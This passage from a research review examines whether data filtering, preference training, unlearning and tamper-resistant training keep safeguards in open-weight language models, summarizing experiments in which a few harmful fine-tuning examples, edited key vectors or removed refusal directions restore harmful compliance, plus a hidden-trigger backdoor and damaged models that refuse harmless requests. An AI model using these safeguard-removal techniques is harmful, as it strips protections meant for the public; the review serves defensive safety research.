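Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they included a model treated with the unlearning method RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model, the one with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the document-filtered one needed only 1.5 times as many.

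The last of those ratios is surprisingly small. *Deep Ignorance* also filtered whole documents, and its abstract reports a more than tenfold improvement over post-training safeguards. The tests are different, but most of the durability in the medical experiment seems to come from filtering individual tokens.

Glarou and Jaggi reused this setup and found a smaller advantage for token filtering. In their largest models, with about a billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 2.16 times as much text as undoing document filtering. Rathi and Radford's ratios imply a factor of nearly 9 at 1.8 billion parameters. Model size may explain some of the difference, because Glarou and Jaggi found a smaller advantage, 1.26 times, at 113 million parameters. They also chose their own filtering rates and used one random seed for pretraining. Token filtering probably resists relearning better than document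 filtering, but how much better is uncertain.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If a filter removes every harmful document, the weights can contain no information about those particular documents. In the notation of information theory,

I(D_H; Θ) = 0

where D_H is the harmful data, Θ is the trained weights and I is the mutual information between them. But this doesn't determine how quickly the model will learn the subject later. Safe text can also teach a model a lot that is useful for a harmful task.

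The paper supports this with an experiment on the published models from *Deep Ignorance*, rewriting some of the unfiltered model's attention weights without changing its output. The unfiltered model then relearned more slowly than the strongly filtered one, although it had lost no knowledge. So slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is missing, because the speed also depends on how the weights are arranged.

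This weakens one argument for the hypothesis without refuting it. The filtered biology models also scored at about chance on the cloze questions before any attack, which doesn't depend on the speed of relearning. An attacker who knew about the rewriting could presumably reverse it, but one with a filtered model would still need the missing text.

### Learning to refuse an unfamiliar subject

If exposure made knowledge easier to control, a model without medical training should be worse at learning to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse common health questions with a one-sentence reply and to answer general requests normally. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions.

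The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the document-filtered model hardly learned to tell health questions from general requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. In a second version of the test, models had to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal. Token removal again did best, and the document-filtered model did better than before, so its earlier poor result may have been partly due to the form of the refusals.

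According to Rathi and Radford, a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones to refuse a filtered subject, which is easier than judging toxicity from context. This would also explain why document filtering did poorly, since the pages that survive the filter still contain some medical words and make the boundary less clear.

The drawback is that token-filtered models represent all unfamiliar subjects in much the same way, which would explain why probes on them were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Probes on document-filtered models did substantially better. The researchers ran this comparison only on their 61-million-parameter models. At that size, token-filtered models also had trouble distinguishing medical from non-medical text, but that gap closed as the models grew, so the gap between medical fields might close too.

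The test also didn't include harmless questions on other subjects missing from the training data. If the model has learned to refuse questions on any unfamiliar subject, it might refuse those too. A developer would want to check this before relying on the method.

Their explanation fits the distinction between propensities and knowledge well, but Rathi and Radford don't draw the same conclusion from it. They expect their findings to extend to filtering for vaguer character traits and for stories about misbehaving AI systems, which O'Brien's group would class as propensities. Experiments by Tice and colleagues give this some support, since filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned choices. So filtering can influence a propensity, but it is still unclear whether it does so as durably as it removes knowledge.

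### Hacking

The hypothesis describes knowledge as both precise and confined to a small set of documents. Hacking requires precision, but the knowledge it draws on is mostly widespread. A working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, has to be exactly right, but writing one mostly takes ordinary programming skill, which a model learns from millions of harmless files.

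Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro provides some evidence on this. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the mid-training data and a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

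Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run arbitrary code on the target. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. Constantin reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

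This result roughly fits the idea that filtering works only for knowledge from a small set of documents, but other factors could also explain it. Moonshot filtered the data after pretraining, which Rathi and Radford found is much less effective, and the new model builds on K3, whose original corpus may have contained a lot of security text. The test also gave the model the code it had to attack, which supplied much of the precise information it needed.

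K3's results suggest that a model's hacking ability can lag behind its general ability. NIST, the US standards institute, tested K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The benchmark records how far a model gets, from triggering a crash to running arbitrary code. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the results fit a US official's allegation that Moonshot trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If that is true, and those outputs contained little hacking, K3 could have learned general coding without much practice at exploits. This explanation is guesswork. The rapid rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro also shows that such a gap need not last.

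It may help to divide hacking further, into knowledge of specific flaws and the skill of finding new ones. A filter could remove the details of a flaw in one version of a program because they are precise and appear in few documents, though an attacker could easily look them up and put them in the prompt. The skill is spread too widely through a model's knowledge of programming for a filter to single it out.

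### Persuasion and grooming

None of these groups tested persuasion or grooming, so any prediction about them has to come from the hypothesis itself.

A model can persuade people without rare or precise facts. It can learn how from advertisements, sermons, political speeches and letters to the editor, which a developer couldn't remove without removing much of ordinary writing. A fraudster may need facts about the victim, but can put those in the prompt. Filtering the training data therefore looks unpromising, and persuasion seems closer to a propensity than to knowledge.

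Training on manipulative text would not necessarily make a model easier to control. Toxicity has a fairly clear direction in activation space, partly because toxic sentences differ in tone from harmless ones. But a dishonest sales pitch and an honest appeal for vaccination may use the same techniques and much the same language. They differ in whether the claims are true and in what the writer wants, and often neither can be judged from a sentence alone. Training on more examples might help a model recognise the difference, or it might just make the model more persuasive.

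Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, is harder still to classify. Single messages may look merely friendly, and recognizing the harm takes a long stretch of conversation and some idea of who is taking part. Rathi and Radford's method would have little to detect, since a groomer uses few words that a model wouldn't meet elsewhere. A filter that judges documents one at a time would miss many cases for the same reason.

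A model trained on real grooming conversations might be better at recognising and ending them. But these conversations involve real victims, and a model that can continue them convincingly would be dangerous if someone removed its safeguards. A developer could instead train a separate classifier on them and keep it private. Platforms could use the classifier to detect grooming, and the released model would never have learned from the conversations. This could also work for other behaviour that is easier to recognise after seeing examples.

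Even offensive language doesn't always fit the hypothesis neatly. Extremist groups use coded insults that look innocent to outsiders, and a model can't recognise the code unless it has been trained on examples of it. In this case, a propensity depends on rare and precise knowledge. Filtering out those examples would stop a model from producing the code unprompted, but would also stop it from helping a moderator understand a post that uses it.

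### An experiment that would decide it

The simplest way to test the hypothesis would be to run the same experiment on offensive language and technical knowledge. Researchers would train identical models on corpora that have the same total number of tokens and differ only in how much of each kind of text they contain. They might include no toxic posts, the usual amount or several times the usual amount, and vary medical papers in the same way. Every model would then get the same steering, preference training and refusal training.

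The researchers would measure harmful output with those safeguards on and again with them removed. They would also fine-tune every model on harmful examples and record how much text it took to undo the safeguards. If the hypothesis is right, extra toxic posts should make toxicity easier to suppress, and filtering them out should give little lasting protection. Extra medical papers should not make medical answers easier to suppress, and filtering them out should leave a model that still performs poorly on medicine after the fine-tuning. The hypothesis would be wrong about knowledge if extra medical papers made medical answers easier to suppress and the suppression survived fine-tuning, and wrong about propensities if filtering out toxic posts gave lasting protection.

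Rathi and Radford came closest to running the medical half of this comparison. They compared training on filtered data with training on the usual amount of medical text, but they never added more, and they didn't try to undo the model's refusals. Li and colleagues ran much of the half on toxic text but didn't try to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

At a small scale, this would take relatively little compute. Testing three amounts of each of the two kinds of text, with three random seeds, would require 18 training runs. If each used as many processor-hours as one of Li's, the total would be under 3,500, compared with about 15,600 for a single model in *Deep Ignorance*. Models of that size are too weak for medical exams, since Rathi and Radford got no useful signal from multiple-choice questions below 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers would have to rely on loss at first, then repeat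 the most informative comparisons with larger models.

A second experiment could test whether filtering works on knowledge because the knowledge is precise or because it is rare. Researchers could invent a set of precise facts and vary how many documents mention each one, so that some were common and others rare. They could do the same with an invented style of insult. If filtering worked for everything rare, including the insults, a developer could judge whether it would work on a new kind of harm by how many documents contain it. If filtering worked only for precise facts, hacking would be a more promising target than Moonshot's results suggest.

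## Whether safety training and steering survive open weights

The case for training on toxic text depends on the model's operator keeping its safeguards in place. Li and colleagues tested four safeguards: a prompt asking for respectful output, steering, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A new operator can leave out the prompt and the steering, and may be able to undo the fine-tuning and DPO with further training.

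### Prompts and steering

An operator can drop the prompt or the steering with no effort, but keeping the steering requires obtaining the directions, installing software that applies them and accepting some loss of fluency. An operator who uses neither would be better off with the clean model, because the model trained on forum posts is more toxic without them.

A developer could probably build the steering into the model. Li and colleagues subtract a fixed vector from each chosen head's output, and a constant term in the same layer would have the same effect. Everyone who downloaded the model would then get the steering, but anyone who found the added term could delete it.

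A toxicity direction can also make a model more toxic. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear probe for toxicity on GPT-2 medium, a small early OpenAI model. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245 on Perspective API's scale of 0 to 1. To generate toxic text for a later experiment, the researchers used the same probe to steer the model toward toxicity.

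Steering can also weaken refusals. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a seven-billion-parameter coding model away from refusing, and its compliance with 30 harmful requests rose from about 10% to 63%. The Harvard group believes that training on forum posts gives a model a cleaner toxicity direction. If so, that training may make the model easier to steer towards abuse as well as away from it, though the group tested only steering away.

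### What preference training leaves in place

DPO trains on pairs of continuations of the same prompt w, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

P = π(y₊ | w) / π_ref(y₊ | w)

N = π(y₋ | w) / π_ref(y₋ | w)

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected text. A model can achieve this without losing the ability to write the rejected text.

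Lee and colleagues looked at what DPO changes inside GPT-2. Each layer of the model contains a component called a multilayer perceptron, which adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the activations x:

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · k_i) v_i

The key vector k_i determines when the value vector v_i switches on, and the value vector determines what it contributes. The researchers found many value vectors that pointed roughly along the toxicity direction and made insults and swear words more likely.

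They then applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic output, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed, with every component keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original version, and the toxic value vectors were still there. Many tiny changes across the layers had together shifted the activations away from the keys that switch those vectors on.

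The researchers reversed this without retraining by editing seven of the model's roughly 98,000 key vectors so that the toxic value vectors activated more readily. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had before the edit.

Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO changes the model so little because preference training discourages large departures from the original. This preserves the model's general ability, but it would also preserve its ability to produce toxic text. They left open whether a different method could remove the toxic vectors instead of avoiding them.

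### A few examples, harmful or harmless

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning easily undoes refusals in larger models. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without giving them the weights. They tested each model on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5. The starting rates vary because the tests used different system prompts.

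| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7b-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none openly harmful | 0% → 72.1% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |

The obedience rates are the highest from several lengths of training. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama took five weight updates. By comparison, Qi and colleagues estimate that developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

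The last two rows show that users can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary datasets for teaching a model to follow instructions, yet a single pass through either one weakened both models' refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be more helpful may work against refusing. Larger updates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, so a careless user could do more damage than these figures suggest.

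### Opposite conclusions from the same findings

Li and colleagues say that papers by Lee's and Qi's groups were a major inspiration for strengthening a model's knowledge of toxicity in pretraining. They expect the resulting representations to be easier to suppress "at deployment time", which assumes that whoever deploys the model wants to suppress them.

O'Brien and colleagues also cite Qi's paper as evidence that even harmless changes to a model can break its safeguards. They respond by trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model altogether. They and the Harvard group agree that post-training leaves much of what a model learned in pretraining intact, and differ mainly over who will control the model afterwards.

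The Harvard group's reading is reasonable for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but Lee's experiment counts against it for open weights. Reversing DPO brought GPT-2 back to the toxicity of its base model, and training on forum posts makes the base model more toxic. If DPO can be reversed in the same way on a model trained on forum posts, that model would end up more toxic than one trained without them and given the same treatment. This is an extrapolation from one small model, but the Harvard group offers no evidence against it.

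Pretraining can affect how long a model keeps its safety training. Lu and colleagues found that a model given harmful drafts with critiques late in pretraining lost fewer of its refusals afterwards. A supporter of toxic pretraining could argue that a better grasp of toxicity might also help a model keep its safety training for longer, but forum posts usually lack the explanations of what is wrong that accompanied those drafts.

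### Refusal loss in newer models

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They ran the whole study on one machine with four consumer graphics cards. On three sets of requests for malicious code, the average attack success rate rose from 52% to 95%. The increase was larger for models that had been refusing. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B complied with 8% of the requests in one set before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards, whereas Llama-3.2-3B had already been complying with 84% of those in another.

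These rates aren't directly comparable with Qi's, because Tian's group counted any answer scoring 3 or more out of 5 as a success. Results also depend on how researchers detect refusals. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses a language model to judge refusals after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics. According to its appendix, searching for stock phrases undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, so studies that use this method may exaggerate the loss of refusals. Qi's and Tian's groups both used language models as judges.

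Tian and colleagues also checked whether the activations of three of their models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning. They trained new linear probes on each model's activations to separate the two, and scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the later layers the probes still scored above 0.97, although the models now complied with at least 96% of the harmful requests in one test set.

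This result fits poorly with the Harvard group's account, in which a clearer representation of toxicity makes a model easier to control. Here the models represented harm clearly but still complied with harmful requests. The comparison is inexact because the probes detected harmful requests rather than abusive language, and new probes can't show that the original safety mechanism was intact. But a clear representation of harm evidently didn't protect these models once someone changed their weights.

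Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, looked for the cause in a small group of directions that refusals depend on. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and followed its response to harmful prompts. The activations moved away from the refusal directions, and the directions themselves also shifted. To see how far training interfered with refusal, they calculated

‖Δh_ref‖ / ‖Δh‖

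where Δh is the change that training pushes for in the activations and Δh_ref is the part of it that lies along the refusal directions. A value near 0 would mean that the model was learning its new task without touching refusal. The value rose sharply during training, along with the attack success rate. Asif and Amiri conclude that general forgetting, one of Qi's two suggestions, can't fully explain the loss.

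Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always make a model more harmful. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), 250 steps of training on an ordinary dataset barely changed the harmfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which went from 1.01 to 1.00. The researchers then rewrote the data in several ways so that the model was more likely to refuse the requests, though the answers were still benign. Before fine-tuning, the model refused between 6% and 88% of the requests, depending on the version. Fine-tuning on versions it refused more often made it more harmful on new requests, apparently because learning to answer requests it would have refused carried over to ones that really were harmful.

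That suggests the risk is greatest for people whose work is close to what models are trained to refuse. A security company that trains a model to answer legitimate questions about malware may weaken the model's refusals much more than a school that trains one on algebra.

### Thousands of modified models

Many people skip fine-tuning and remove the refusal mechanism directly. The method grew out of a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals, called the refusal direction, could determine whether it refused. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes how removing this direction from the weights changes the model lastingly, so nobody has to steer it each time it runs.

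*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The figure counts tags, so it doesn't show how well each removal worked or how many people use the models. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking, but another modified version remained, whose maker says it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

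According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, said it protected the model at release by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Stokel-Walker adds that when Anthropic's researchers removed the model's safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

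Some of the people involved dispute that removing safety training is a problem. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and calls safety training censorship. Arditi said he felt "a bit torn".

### Defences and who runs the training

Several defences preserve refusals well when the developer runs the fine-tuning. Tian's group designed one called SafeHold for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The company chooses eight harmful prompts and one standard refusal, and at every training step the model minimises

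L = L_customer + 0.6 L_anchor + L_refusal

The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. The second measures how far the model's choice of first token in reply to the eight prompts has drifted from the original model's. The third is the loss on the whole standard refusal. Training on the whole refusal matters because a damaged model often starts to refuse and then complies. In one test, the model still produced harmful content for 22 of the 32 requests for which it was most likely to open with a refusal.

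Tian and colleagues compared SafeHold with five earlier defences, using the same 300 harmful examples and five models.

| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.1% |
| Vaccine | Before fine-tuning | 93.9% |
| SafeMERGE | After fine-tuning | 82.8% |
| SBR | During fine-tuning | 73.1% |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | During and after | 49.8% |
| LiSA | During fine-tuning | 47.4% |
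| SafeHold | During fine-tuning | 23.1% |

SafeHold's 23% is lower than the models' rate of 52% before any fine-tuning, and the models it defended also wrote working code more often than the undefended ones. The undefended models complied with nearly every harmful request but, oddly, refused 59% of harmless ones in a test of excessive caution. The attack may have damaged them in other ways too.

None of this helps against an attacker who has the weights, because they can drop the last two terms from the formula and use ordinary fine-tuning, with its 95% success rate. The Tsinghua group's safety reflections failed in the same way. Vaccine is the only defence in the table that a developer could apply before release and leave in the weights, and it lowered the success rate by about one percentage point.

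Qi and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, mixing safe examples into the fine-tuning data. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the model was fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, the lowest rate with safe examples was 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. A company can require its customers to include safe examples and can test each model after training, though a test may miss a backdoor. One of Qi's models gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of plain requests but to 63.3% of requests that included a hidden trigger.

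For open weights, such methods mainly help people who want to keep the safeguards. Asif and Amiri's method trains small add-on modules while penalising changes along the refusal directions. It kept attack success close to that of the original models, and a company could use it when adapting a model to its own documents. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* proposes copying the refusal direction from the original model into a fine-tuned one whose safeguards are already damaged. Makers of fine-tuning software could switch on such protections by default, as Qi and colleagues suggested for mixing in safe examples. That might prevent many accidental losses of safeguards, but an attacker would turn the protections off.

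### A comparison that seems to be missing

No published study seems to have given the same safety training to a model pretrained on toxic text and one pretrained on clean text, removed it from both and compared the results. Li and colleagues come closest by reporting how a model of each kind behaves without steering, but a model that has never had a safeguard may behave differently from one that has had its safeguard trained away.

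Their models after DPO would be the natural ones to use. If undoing the DPO took far more data in the forum-trained model than in the clean one, toxic pretraining would have a benefit that survives release. If it took the same amount in both, the forum-trained model would probably end up at least as toxic as the clean one, and toxic pretraining would have given the developer no protection against an attacker.

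A heavy attack might hide the difference in durability. Tian's undefended models started with success rates anywhere from 8% to 84%, but all finished between 88% and 99%. Researchers would learn more by testing after ten examples and again after fifty, and by including harmless fine-tuning, where even a modest difference would affect many more users.

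## Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

A developer may want the benefits of harmful text but accept that refusal training and steering won't survive a release. That developer could train the model on everything, then try to delete the dangerous knowledge before publishing the weights, or make it so hard to reach that few people would succeed. This plan depends on whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it.

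### How the methods work

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text. The forget set covers what the developer wants to remove, such as papers on dangerous viruses. The retain set covers what the model should keep, such as general biology. The simplest method, gradient difference, minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain

where both terms are the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, while the second term keeps it good at predicting everything else.

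RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the model's activations instead of its predictions. Its designers published it together with the WMDP benchmark. If h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer for a text x, and h₀(x) for those of the original model, RMU minimises

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where x_f comes from the forget set, x_r comes from the retain set, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term drives the activations for dangerous text towards a meaningless vector. The second holds the activations for harmless text where they were. When a question is about dangerous viruses, the later layers receive noise and can't work out the answer. But nothing in the formula requires those later layers to lose any facts they store.

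Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, trains the model until its activations on harmful text, h(x_f), are nearly at right angles to those of the original model, h₀(x_f), so that their cosine similarity is close to 0. It does not use a random target.

Latent adversarial training adds an opponent to the training process. At each step, a search procedure looks for a small shift δ in the activations that brings the unwanted behaviour back, and the model then learns to behave well despite the shift:

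min over θ of max over δ of L(θ, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights, L is high when the model shows the unwanted behaviour, and ε limits the size of the shift. Developers can combine this with another method, such as RMU.

### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

All these methods can bring a model's score on questions about dangerous biology close to chance. A low score doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. Fine-tuning the model on the unlearned facts wouldn't show this either, because it might teach the model those facts again.

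In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger found a way around this. They begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. An unlearning method has removed that fact only if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. In the notation of information theory,

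I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer to the question and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning.

To estimate how much knowledge remains in the weights after unlearning, researchers collect independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on one part, T, and test it on the other part, V. If the model gets better at V, the improvement must come from knowledge that was still in the weights, since T contains nothing about V.

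The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For each dataset, Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the unlearned model on 628 questions for up to six passes, tested it on 157 others, and compared its accuracy with that of the original model after the same fine-tuning. They tested facts from pretraining, including the dates of historical events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. When unlearning lowered accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%, the model recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on these facts, whichever method was used. Much stronger RMU settings seriously reduced accuracy on other subjects, but most of the accuracy on the unlearned facts was still recoverable.

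The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, for instance, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would score 25% on average, so the recovered model would be about 28 points above chance and the original 35, a recovery of about 79%.

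Results were very different for facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. The researchers taught it the birthdays of invented people and then unlearned them. After unlearning by gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the model recovered less than 35% of its original accuracy when trained on T. This is near complete removal, since a model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31% after the same training. RMU still left most of the accuracy recoverable. Some unlearning research relies on made-up facts like these, which probably makes the methods look better than they would be on knowledge from pretraining.

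A good result on this test doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. A method could in principle hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed some birthdays but still answered questions about others. Fine-tuning on part of the hidden set raised accuracy on the rest of it from 35% to 83%. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practice on one task helps with others.

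### Ten harmless examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning is harder to undo than refusal training. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model that originally scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio. One was trained with RMU, one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), and one with ordinary DPO on refusals, limited to the WMDP subjects for a fair comparison. NPO resembles DPO but trains only on the answers to avoid. They then fine-tuned each version on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the dangerous material by design.

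| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After 10 harmless examples | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered fully. RMU, then among the best unlearning methods, was the quickest to fail. Removing certain directions from the activations while the model ran brought the RMU version to 64.7% without any fine-tuning. NPO was somewhat more resistant, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

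RMU did better than DPO in one test. When the researchers tried to read answers directly from the intermediate activations, they got 32% right for RMU and 48% for DPO. This fits RMU's formula, which scrambles the activations passed between layers and leaves the stored facts alone. Łucki and colleagues conclude that current unlearning, like safety training, mostly obscures dangerous knowledge.

### Training against simulated attackers

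If fine-tuning undoes unlearning so easily, a developer could try to prepare the model for fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR, for tampering attack resistance. The developer repeatedly plays the attacker, sees what the attack achieves, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The objective is to minimise

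λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where the expectation E is an average over simulated attacks, L_TR is high when an attack has succeeded, L_retain is high when the model has lost general ability, and the two λ values set the balance. For biology, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Apply an initial safeguard that pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards random vectors.
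2. Start the outer loop, which repeats 750 times. Sample simulated attacks from a set of six, which differ in their data and learning rate.
3. Run the inner loop. Fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At intervals along the way, measure L_TR on dangerous text that the attack didn't use, and record the gradient.
4. Discard the copy. On harmless text, calculate the gradient of L_retain for the original weights.
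5. Update the original weights with the weighted sum of the two gradients, then return to step 2.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original. Calculating the gradient exactly would require tracing how each starting weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps, which would take far too much memory.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high loss for the attacker, the model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. They then rewarded high entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With that change, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

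They tested the finished model, based on Llama 3 8B Instruct, against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The general score below is accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the dangerous material.

| Safeguard | General score | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR's initial safeguard alone | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
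| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The simulated attacks were clearly responsible for the resistance, but they also reduced general ability. The most resistant version lost almost 13 points, more than many developers would accept. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning on harmful conversations, the TAR model complied with 64% of attempts to break its safeguards, compared with 73% for the ordinary model. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR model complied with 31% and the ordinary model with 15%.

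Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the model's economics score by five points and its dangerous biology score by only two, so people could still adapt it for harmless uses. However, attacks that failed to restore the dangerous knowledge usually left the model poor at other subjects too. This suggests the safeguard works partly by causing fine-tuning on certain data to badly damage the model.

### Eight methods under eleven attacks

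In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on TAR and seven other methods. They used each method to unlearn dangerous biology from Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight versions per method at different stages. They also included a TAR model that its designers had published, which brought the total to 65 models. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the weights or activations. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

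The table shows the best version of some of the methods. Fluency is the score on MT-Bench, a test of long written answers, as a share of the maximum.

| Method | WMDP-Bio before attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 64% | 78% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 52% | 13% |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 59% | 68% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 60% | 71% |
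| Circuit breaking | 26% | 66% | 61% | 76% |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 54% | 12% |

Circuit breaking gave the best balance between removing biology knowledge and keeping other abilities, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared circuit breaking with filtering. Latent adversarial training gave RMU no visible protection against tampering, perhaps because it prepares a model for shifts in its activations, whereas the strongest attacks tested changed its weights. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

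TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But the TAR models could hardly write fluently, so Che and colleagues consider their resistance unremarkable. Tamirisa's group had measured its biology model's general ability with MMLU, which can miss a loss of fluency because the model only has to choose among four options.

### How small changes altered the verdict

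*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Princeton and Google, is the most detailed challenge to TAR. It also re-examined representation noising (RepNoise), which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. The original RepNoise paper had reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper had originally claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

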